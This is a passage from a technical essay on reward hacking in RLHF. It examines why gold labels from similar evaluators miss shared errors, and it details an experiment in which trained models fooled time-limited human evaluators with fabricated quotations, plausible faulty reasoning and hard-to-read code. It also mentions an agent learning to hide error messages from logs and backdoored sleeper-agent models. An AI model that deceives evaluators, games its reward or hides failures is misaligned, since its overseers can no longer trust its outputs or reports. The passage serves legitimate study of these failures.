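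The proofs assume a single prompt, a much simplified model and exact gradients, so they show how training can go wrong but not how often. Shang and colleagues tried to use the theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. They ignored a reward model's ranking mistakes when the worse outputs scored too low to gain probability during training. This measure usually predicted better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The "ground truth" in the main version of this test was another reward model, so the test could not reveal a human error that both reward models had learned.

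### When an exploit also fools people

Training raises the reward model's score, which is not the same as human approval. A reward model fitted to many evaluators keeps b, the error they share, and adds an error of its own, d, where it has learned people's preferences badly or meets answers unlike any it was fitted to:

training reward = correctness + b + d

Training can exploit either error. If it exploits d, the model produces outputs that score well but people dislike, such as the long history of the calendar that never gives a number. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier system that was trained on a simple word-overlap score and wrote barely readable summaries. These failures do less harm because people can spot them and reject the outputs.

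Wen and colleagues also explain why fooling the reward model is easier than fooling people. During training, the model gets direct feedback from the automatic reward, which is often simple, but none from the people who will later judge its outputs. A trick that works on the reward model therefore has to carry over to people. It does when it exploits the error b, because the reward model then overrates an answer for the same reason that people do. Even then, the trick works only on people who share the error, and an evaluator with more time or expertise may not be fooled.

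Their programming task illustrates a shared weakness. In a pilot study, evaluators judged programs largely by writing a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The correlation with an evaluator's judgements was 0.59 for this reward, 0.63 for another evaluator's judgements and 0.49 for actual correctness. The reward thus matched evaluators' judgements more closely than actual correctness did, which suggests that it had captured some of their blind spots.

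After training, some of the model's incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. This would be expected if programs that work only on simple inputs can pass simple tests no matter who writes them. A later re-run casts doubt on the experiment's main results, so these programs are better evidence of how an exploit can transfer than of how often it does.

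In the formal model of Lang and colleagues, the evaluator's errors transfer completely. They assume unlimited comparisons, which removes d and leaves only the evaluator's mistaken belief. In their example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. An evaluator who takes a clean log as a sign of success prefers a failed installation with hidden errors to one that shows them, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. The evaluator errs partly because they don't know how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would judge the agent correctly on average, since a clean log from an agent that hides errors is weak evidence of success. Real evaluators lack this knowledge, and a cue they have learned to trust can lose its value as training changes the model.

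Better reward models may therefore change which errors training exploits. More data and larger networks can shrink d, which reduces the failures that people would notice. They cannot shrink b, so the exploits that remain are more likely to also fool the evaluators.

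## Why gold labels from the same kind of evaluator cannot show the error

Experimenters check whether training has exploited a reward model by comparing the training reward with a gold reward. This comparison reveals mistakes that only the reward model makes, but not mistakes it learned from people if the gold reward comes from similar people, because both scores are then wrong in the same direction.

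### Splitting the error in two

The error in the training reward is its distance from correctness, and a gold reward divides that distance into two parts:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_gold) + (R_gold − R*)

The first bracket is the proxy error, how far the reward model departs from the gold labels. The second is the gold error, how far the gold labels depart from the truth. In a testbed, the experimenter has both R_train and R_gold, and so can compute the proxy error for any output. Computing the gold error requires R*, which the experimenter does not have, since otherwise they would have used it as the gold reward.

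Suppose the gold reward is the average of many judgements by the same kind of evaluator whose judgements trained the reward model. The gold reward is then correctness + b, where b is the error that these evaluators share. The training reward is correctness + b + d, where d is the reward model's own error. Subtracting the gold reward from the training reward leaves only d, so the experimenter cannot detect b, however large it is.

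Exploiting b also looks like progress, because the more often an output fools evaluators, the higher its gold reward. In the earlier three-answer example, an experimenter who used approval as the gold reward would record a reward of 57% before training, 79% after moderate optimisation and 86% after strong optimisation, with a proxy error of zero throughout. The gold error at those three stages was 7, 6 and 46 points.

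### Why more labels do not help

Experimenters often try to improve gold labels by asking several people and taking a majority vote. If each of five evaluators has a chance q of judging an output wrongly, and their votes are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

When evaluators err independently, a majority vote of five cuts a 30% error rate to about 16%, and a vote of nine cuts it to about 10%. But voting amplifies a shared error, as it did with the rule of four. If 90% of the population wrongly accepts a convincing output, a majority of five accepts it about 99% of the time.

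An experimenter cannot tell from an average error rate which of these cases applies. A 30% error rate could mean that evaluators have a 30% chance of error on every output, in which case voting helps. It could also mean that nearly everyone is wrong about the same 30% of outputs and right about the rest. Voting then leaves the error rate at 30%, and a model trained on the labels can learn to exploit those consistent mistakes.

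A majority vote can even increase the apparent progress. If five evaluators had voted on each gold label in the three-answer example, the gold reward would have risen from 59% to 91% and then 97%, while correctness rose from 50% to 73% and then fell to 40%.

### What agreement between evaluators measures

Developers commonly report how often evaluators agree, or a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

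κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Neither statistic distinguishes shared knowledge from a shared misconception.

Two evaluators who each approve a convincing wrong answer 90% of the time agree about it 82% of the time. If they each approve correct answers 80% of the time, they agree about those only 68% of the time. Strong optimisation in the three-answer example therefore raises agreement from 69% to 76% while correctness falls.

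Kappa, by contrast, drops from 0.38 to 0.02 after training, which shows that the outputs have become more alike to evaluators. Both good and bad training can cause this. If training had made every answer correct, kappa would drop to zero, because evaluators would have no differences between answers to agree about.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. They developed it for medical records, where several clinicians may record the same fact about a patient differently. The method treats the truth as a hidden variable. If s is the share of outputs that are right, the probability of a particular set of labels is

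s × ∏ P(label from rater j | right) + (1 − s) × ∏ P(label from rater j | wrong)

where ∏ means multiplying over the raters. An algorithm starts from a provisional truth, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the likely truth, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of the answers are right, and three raters judge 90%, 80% and 70% of them correctly, with mistakes equally likely on right and wrong answers. The first and second raters agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. For any pair, 2 × agreement − 1 equals (2 × one accuracy − 1) × (2 × the other accuracy − 1). This gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and so

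(2 × first rater's accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The first rater's accuracy is therefore 90%, calculated without any known answers. The equation also has a solution at 10%, because three raters who were wrong as often as these are right would agree just as often. To rule this out, an analyst has to assume that raters mostly do better than chance.

The multiplication in the formula depends on a stronger assumption, conditional independence. Given whether an answer is right, one rater's mistake must not change the probability that another rater makes one. Raters who respond to the same confident tone break this assumption, because when one of them accepts a false answer, the others are more likely to have accepted it too.

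Suppose the same three raters instead judge whether an answer looks right, with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy, and looking right matches being right only 60% of the time. Their labels agree exactly as often as before, so the method again returns 90%, 80% and 70%, but their accuracies at judging whether an answer is right are 58%, 56% and 54%. The method has found the hidden variable that best explains the raters' agreement, which here is whether an answer looks right. An analyst can relax the independence assumption, but must then supply other information, such as a few answers whose correctness is already known.

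### Preferences and mistakes can produce the same behaviour

A researcher might hope to separate what evaluators want from the mistakes they make by studying their choices more closely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone cannot do this. They describe a person by a reward, meaning what the person wants, and a planner, meaning everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases. Many different pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. An evaluator who says that 1900 had 366 days could fit any of these descriptions:

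| What the evaluator wants | How the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Sensibly, but with a mistaken rule for leap years |
| Wrong answers | By consistently working against their own goal, with the same mistaken rule |
| Whatever they actually choose | Perfectly rationally |
| The opposite of whatever they choose | By always doing what serves their goal worst |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

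Watching the evaluator for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict every choice.

Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that gives the description. They show that the last three descriptions are about as simple as any can be, since each adds almost nothing to a record of the behaviour. Describing someone as wanting wrong answers is about as simple as describing them as wanting correct ones, because the two descriptions differ only by two minus signs. A realistic account has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine, and why. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic account more complex than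 the absurd ones, though they offer this as a conjecture.

We are confident that evaluators don't want wrong answers because of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. RLHF has its own normative assumption built in. The Bradley-Terry formula treats people as noisily rational, so the better option is always more likely to win. Under that assumption, the choices determine a reward up to a constant for each prompt, but a systematic mistake counts as a preference. If evaluators consistently choose the wrong answer 366, the reward model learns that they want that answer.

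The result is less troubling for factual questions, because an experimenter does not have to infer the number of days in the year 1900 from anyone's preferences. It shows only that analyzing the labels, however cleverly, cannot remove the need for outside information.

### Models that learn to predict the evaluator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) approaches a similar problem by starting with the model. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on scenes that people can judge from the video.

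Training could produce a direct translator, which answers from the system's own understanding of the scene, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

The direct translator and the human simulator both fit the training labels perfectly if the people who label the scenes make no mistakes, but the human simulator fits better if they do, because it reproduces their mistakes. A test with labels from the same people has the same bias. Suppose labellers are predictably wrong on 100 of 1,000 test questions. A human simulator can score 100%, while a direct translator that knows every answer scores 90%. Adding more questions of the same kind only makes the experimenter more confident in the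 wrong ranking.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and developers hope that a model trained on those labels will also catch subtle faults the engineer would miss.

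If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent provably becomes an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator is perfect during training but would err on some later case, a training method that does not distinguish between capable agents may still produce the simulator.

A robustly capable model is optimal in every variation of the environment, which no real model is. The second theorem also shows only that the simulator is possible. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem does not show how likely they are to produce the simulator.

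Christiano and colleagues consider changing who supplies the labels. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another who is watching, and then the operator, who knows what really happened, labels the scene. A reporter that simulates the watcher now gets some answers wrong. The researchers still reject this as a complete solution because they want a method that works in the worst case, and a reporter could reason as well as any human yet fail on tampering that no human understands. But when someone can understand and plant an error, the operator's labels can reveal it and the watcher's cannot.

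### The gold-model testbed

Gao and colleagues built a testbed in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, replaces human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Later researchers have repeatedly copied this testbed.

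To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the log ratio that appears in RLHF's drift penalty. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. If D is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

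Best-of-n: R_gold = D(a − cD)

Reinforcement learning: R_gold = D(a − c log D)

The constants a and c (α and β in Gao and colleagues' notation) depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises and c how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at D = a/2c and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at D = exp(a/c − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

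Both curves describe overoptimisation relative to the gold model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. Their mundane example is labellers choosing options that "only appear to match their intent", and they cite the simulated hand that seemed to grasp a ball. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the more philosophical difficulties.

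An invented case shows how much this omission could matter. Let a = 1 and c = 0.25 for best-of-n, so the gold reward peaks at D = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Suppose the gold error grows as 0.25D² because the chosen answers become more convincing as well as better. Correctness is then D(1 − 0.5D), which peaks at D = 1, the best of about six answers, and returns to its starting level at D = 2. An experimenter who stopped at the gold peak would have gained no correctness. The testbed's curve would look the same as if the gold error were zero.

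Collecting new labels during training does not solve this either. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning adds cD log k to the final gold reward, assuming a and c stay the same and the distances from each round add up. The gain comes from correcting the proxy before it drifts too far from its labels. In ordinary RLHF, new judgements from the same people would correct d in the same way, but they would also reintroduce b in every round.

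### Groups of reward models with the same errors

A developer can train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' design. Coste's team used a public 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences as the gold model and trained five proxies with different random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and did so in reinforcement learning when combined with a small drift penalty.

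Human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time, and Coste and colleagues imitated this disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels at random. Because the flips are random, they contain no consistent mistake that a language model could exploit.

If the people who supplied the labels shared a mistake, reward model i would score an output as correctness + b + dᵢ, where b is the shared error and dᵢ is the model's own error. Taking the lowest score in the group gives correctness + b + the smallest dᵢ. A disagreement penalty depends on how much the dᵢ vary, and b is the same for every model. Both methods guard against one faulty reward model, but neither removes b.

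In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the outputs that optimisation produced, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

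Groups of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. When the researchers used them to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for groups that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

The researchers then looked for behaviours that every member of a group rewarded, and found five. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%, both for the group and for three of its members. Training on preferences between summaries doubled summary length and the amount of text copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, which reduces the risk of false claims but makes the summaries less useful.

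Not all of these errors came from the evaluators. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But lists were about equally common in the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. The reward models had apparently generalised in the same wrong way from the same data. A gold model trained on that data may make the same mistake, and the testbed would then fail to show both the human error and part of the reward models' own error.

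Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. They judged the optimised models first with a large reward model trained on the same preference data, then with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance. Because only the judge changed, the difference in results is a reason to doubt at least one of the judges, though PaLM 2's judgements don't settle which summary is better.

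### Testbeds in 2025 and 2026

Recent testbeds still take their gold rewards from models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual reason, that human feedback is expensive. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a reward model's score serves as the true reward of a summary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model to "approximate true human preference scores".

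*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues' gold model, and proxies with up to 4 billion. A larger gold model may imitate its training labels more faithfully, including the errors they share.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a public reward model as gold for its smaller language models and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, for the larger ones. A general-purpose model used as a judge may not share every error of a particular group of raters, but it has errors of its own. In the sycophancy comparison described earlier, model judges chose the flattering version of an answer more often than people did.

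*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) states the problem most explicitly. Its gold model was trained on preferences between stories, inferred from Reddit votes. The paper treats this model as a learned reference point, not an independent measure of writing quality, and warns that agreeing with the votes on existing stories does not make it reliable on stories written by a newly trained model. The 2022 design is still in use, though a handful of papers cannot show how common it is.

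### What a gold model can measure

A gold-model testbed is a good way to study how a reward model diverges from the labels it was trained on. The gold labels do not have to be true, because the testbed measures how well one network learns to imitate another from a limited sample. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more data both raised gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. The drift penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their settings.

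A fall in the gold reward is also more informative than a rise. The gold reward is correctness + b, so it can fall only if correctness falls or evaluators overrate the outputs less. When training changes b, the change is upward, because b is part of the reward. A falling gold reward therefore usually means that correctness has fallen by at least as much. There are exceptions, such as a model that switches from saying 366 to saying 365, but training on approval is unlikely to cause that. A rising gold reward could come from higher correctness or higher b.

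Researchers can also study systematic error in a testbed if they choose the error in advance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* altered the proxy so that, among the highest-scoring outputs, the better ones received lower scores. This resembles an evaluator who most prefers misleading answers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assigns numerical true rewards to a few imaginary outputs instead of using a gold model. It compares two flawed proxies with the same largest overestimate, 0.9. One overrates rare outputs, and optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The other overrates an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start.

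When the truth is known, an experimenter can measure both the proxy error and the gold error. But the experimenter has to choose the form of the mistake, so the results show what that mistake would cause, not whether real evaluators make it.

### When approval is the truth

The argument assumes that an output can be wrong even though people approve of it, which makes little sense for some requests. If someone asks for a bedtime story and enjoys it, no further fact makes the story a bad answer. Approval and correctness are then the same thing, so the gold error is zero and labels from similar readers are the right test. This objection holds for a large part of what people ask language models for. Reddit votes are therefore a more reasonable standard for stories than for medical advice.

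Many requests, however, combine taste with fact. A retirement speech can delight the audience but give the wrong year for when the person was hired. Only the audience can judge whether the speech was moving, but the year is better checked against a personnel file. A single approval score combines style and accuracy, so training can raise the score by improving the style even while the facts get worse.

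People's hurried approval can also misrepresent their own taste. A rater who reads only the first page may approve a story whose ending they would have disliked. The gold error is the difference between this quick opinion and the one they would have formed by finishing the story. Adding raters who also stop after one page would not reveal it.

People may sometimes have no settled opinion to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes what people say about their own values. A developer who trains on taste then has to decide which of a person's judgements should count, and cannot settle this by collecting more labels.

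### Better evaluators and visible disagreement

Evaluators who have more time or knowledge are not the same kind of evaluator, and comparing them with the original group can reveal part of the shared error:

R_crowd − R* = (R_crowd − R_expert) + (R_expert − R*)

The experimenter can measure the first bracket but not the second, which may be much smaller. In Wu and Aji's experiment, for example, the experts still made a milder form of the crowdworkers' error.

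For a given mistake, two evaluators are of the same kind if both would make it, whatever their job titles. A historian with an hour but no reference book may still believe that every fourth year is a leap year, while a schoolchild who looks up the rule will not. Extra time helps with errors that come from haste but does little to correct a false belief that the evaluator has no reason to doubt.

Disagreements between evaluators can expose mistakes without any outside source of truth, but they don't determine the error rate. When two people give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors disagreed 27% of the time, so if every comparison had a right answer, their average error rate was at least 13.5%. But it could have been as high as 86.5%, because evaluators who reversed every verdict would disagree equally often.

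Disagreement also does not show who is mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Their earlier and later answers conflicted, but no one can tell whether the argument corrected or misled them without a view about which choice is rational.

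Disagreement between evaluators can still help an experimenter choose which outputs an expert should review, but it can miss convincing errors. If every output on which two evaluators differed went to a specialist, then at the approval rates in the three-answer example, the specialist would review 32% of the correct answers but only 18% of the convincing wrong ones.

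## The 2024 experiment on question answering and programming

The experiment by Wen and colleagues can show whether training a model has made people easier to fool, which a gold-model testbed cannot. They trained language models with RLHF, gave people a few minutes to judge each output, and compared those judgements with answers that other people had settled earlier without a time limit. They reported that training raised approval in all three setups while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed that evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, citing truncated inputs and a corrected re-run that did not show the effect.

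Wen and colleagues call it unintended sophistry (U-Sophistry) when a model becomes better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers without any developer intending it. They contrast it with intended sophistry (I-Sophistry), which researchers deliberately produce through special prompts, training data or rewards. For example, in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a "sleeper agent" to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. Such experiments show that a model can mislead people, but not that ordinary training would produce a model that does.

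People could easily spot earlier unintended exploits, such as the barely readable summaries mentioned above, so those exploits were weak evidence too. Wen and colleagues wanted an unintended exploit that fooled people.

### Tasks with answers settled in advance

The first task uses QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. Each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and has four possible answers. Three to five people, working without a time limit, determined which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose one of the two and write an argument for it. Its output counted as correct if it chose the right answer, regardless of the argument's quality.

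The second task uses APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic programming problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and unit tests (34 on average), which run a program on a given input and check what it returns. People wrote these tests without a time limit too. The model had to write a solution in Python, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The QuALITY labels are human-derived, but they can reveal errors that the evaluators in the experiment shared. The people who set the labels had time to read the passage. Evaluators had only three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,800 words) takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The labels were also set before the model wrote its arguments, so the arguments could not influence them. A more persuasive model could therefore win more approval from evaluators without changing whether its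 answers matched the labels.

Human gold labels can therefore be independent enough for a particular test, even with some errors, if the people who made them had time or information that the evaluators lacked. Several careful readers may still agree on a doubtful reading of an ambiguous question, and the experiment would then count some good answers as wrong. But the labels stay the same before and after training, so such mistakes are more likely to make the comparison less precise than to create a large rise in false positives.

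### Three training rewards

For question answering, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then optimised each model against an automatic reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm.

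| Setup | Source of the training reward | Size of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | People's judgements of single answers with arguments, from an earlier study of debate | 8,525 judgements |
| Question answering, general reward | Users' choices between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena | 38,716 comparisons |
| Programming | Whether the program passes the problem's two simplest unit tests | No human judgements |

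The task-specific reward was based on judgements from the earlier study, whose participants were told to do their best and had no time limit. People or GPT-4 wrote the arguments. The general reward is closer to common practice because its data came from a public site whose votes developers use to train and compare models.

The programming setup is RLHF only in a loose sense. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they used the two-test reward described earlier. They found the simplest tests for each problem by counting how many of the starting model's programs passed each test. The people whose judgements appear in the results played no part in the training.

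### Evaluators and their incentives

The evaluators were better prepared than most crowdworkers. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 45 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers dropped anyone who was very inaccurate or simply agreed with the model, which left 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They dropped people whose explanations read like ChatGPT's or who wrote tests in the wrong input format.

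Evaluators judging an answer saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes. Those judging a program had ten minutes and could write test inputs and run the code. The interface blocked copying so evaluators could not paste the program into a chatbot. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one, and none saw the same question twice. The study took 150 hours of human work.

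Evaluators recorded their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for any other judgement. For programs, a correct judgement earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at partial confidence, a wrong judgement earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at partial confidence, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with a 50% chance of being right could therefore expect $5 from declaring full confidence, $3 from partial confidence and $2 from "unsure". Full confidence pays the most on average whenever the chance of being right is above one in six. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

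### Approval, correctness and error

For each task, the researchers compared the two models on 250 questions. They first drew 200, split equally between questions both models got right and questions both got wrong, and then 50 that only one model got right. They reweighted the judgements to represent the full set of questions when calculating correctness, human approval and evaluation error, which is the share of outputs on which R_human and R* differ. They also measured the evaluator false positive rate. The paper's definitions of evaluation error and the false positive rate use R_train instead of R_human, evidently by mistake.

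| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. If the experimenters had used these evaluators' judgments as gold labels, they would have recorded an improvement in all three setups. Developers sometimes find a bad exploit by reading a few outputs themselves, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human evaluators too. A developer who skims an argument in three minutes has no advantage over the people in the study.

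The changes in approval and error also show which kind of mistake became more common. Approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs that evaluators wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject, and evaluation error is the sum of those two shares. For the general reward, the published changes imply that wrong acceptances rose by about 9.3 points, as a share of all outputs, and wrong rejections fell by about 1.9. If correctness stayed exactly level in the programming setup, nearly all of the added error there came from accepting wrong programs.

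With the task-specific reward, evaluation error rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and rejected right answers by about 5. Evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to approve. Their final error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, partly because "unsure" counts as an error when the answer is right.

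Chance could easily explain the 6.0-point rise in approval but is unlikely to explain the 14.3-point rise. With 250 independent judgements of each model, chance alone would typically move the difference in approval by about 4.5 points. The false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points, while chance would typically produce a change of about 7 points with only about 100 questions per setup. These rough calculations ignore the reweighting and the fact that each evaluator judged many outputs. They also ignore variation between training runs, because each row compares a starting model with only one trained model.

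### Comparing false positives on the same questions

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could rise just because training had corrected the answers to easy questions and left errors on hard ones, where evaluators have more trouble spotting wrong answers.

The restriction is especially useful for question answering. Because there are only two options, two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same wrong answer. Evaluators therefore saw the same question, passage and wrong answer, and only the argument differed. The rises from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% measure how much more convincing the trained models' arguments were. (The two starting figures differ even though they describe the same starting model, because each trained model was wrong on a different set of questions.)

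The comparison is less exact for programming because some wrong programs are much closer to correct than others. A program that fails one of 34 tests is harder to reject than one that fails them all. If training moved wrong programs closer to being correct, the false positive rate would rise, and some of that rise would reflect real progress that the all-or-nothing measure of correctness misses. The published examples are mixed. In one, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the starting model's passed none. In another, the starting model's program passed 58.3% and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet evaluators rejected the better program and approved the worse one.

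### Arguments that convinced evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written explanations to find out what had persuaded them. Both models invented evidence for wrong answers. Evaluators often dismissed the starting model's invented evidence as nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but found the trained model's more convincing.

One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave general arguments, such as higher revenue from publication fees. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers, dates and sums of money, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics in the article". The quoted figures concern gains to the British and Australian economies, so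 they would not support the answer even if they were real. The evaluator could have found the fabrication by searching the passage for the quotations, but had little time to do so in three minutes.

Real quotations can also mislead evaluators, and checking that they are genuine does not expose the error. Another question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. An evaluator noticed that the starting model's quotation did not rule out robots. The trained model chose more convincing passages, and the evaluator who read them thought they provided the evidence needed.

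The trained models also contradicted themselves less. The starting model sometimes defended one option at the start of an argument and the other at the end, so evaluators could tell that something was wrong before they opened the passage. Some of the trained models' arguments contained a faulty step that looked like ordinary reasoning. One concluded that journals which let authors pay for open access must practise "green" open access, a term that normally refers to making a copy available outside the journal. An evaluator described this argument as having "reasonable logic".

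In this experiment, training with a reward that favoured consistency removed contradictions from answers without making the answers more accurate. This did harm because contradictions had given evaluators an easy way to detect wrong answers. A reward for consistency need not reward falsehood, and consistency is usually a virtue in an argument.

### Programs that passed evaluators' tests

After training, wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Hard-to-read code also contributed to evaluators' mistakes. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3%. The problem gave a list of 1s and −1s and asked whether rearranging the list could make a given stretch of it sum to zero. The starting model put its logic in a small function called "check", and the evaluator found the mistake by reading it. The trained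 model wrote one long block of nested loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow it turned to testing, and the program passed all their tests.

The pattern extended beyond the chosen examples. Among incorrect programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths a program can take. The training reward depended only on the results of two tests, not on how the code was written. The loss of readability was therefore probably a by-product of training, but it still made errors harder for people to find.

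Evaluators also looked for code likely to fail in unusual cases. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, they quickly rejected the starting model's program because one line looked up earlier customers in the queue without checking that there were any. The trained model's program was still wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests that the evaluator wrote. Avoiding a common bug is an improvement, but it also removed a sign that evaluators had been using to detect deeper errors.

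### Checks on the evaluators

Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible evaluators alone could have produced the result. The error rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with the programming reward. A paired t-test of whether the average change per person could plausibly be zero gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with ten programmers, but the effect clearly does not come from one or two people.

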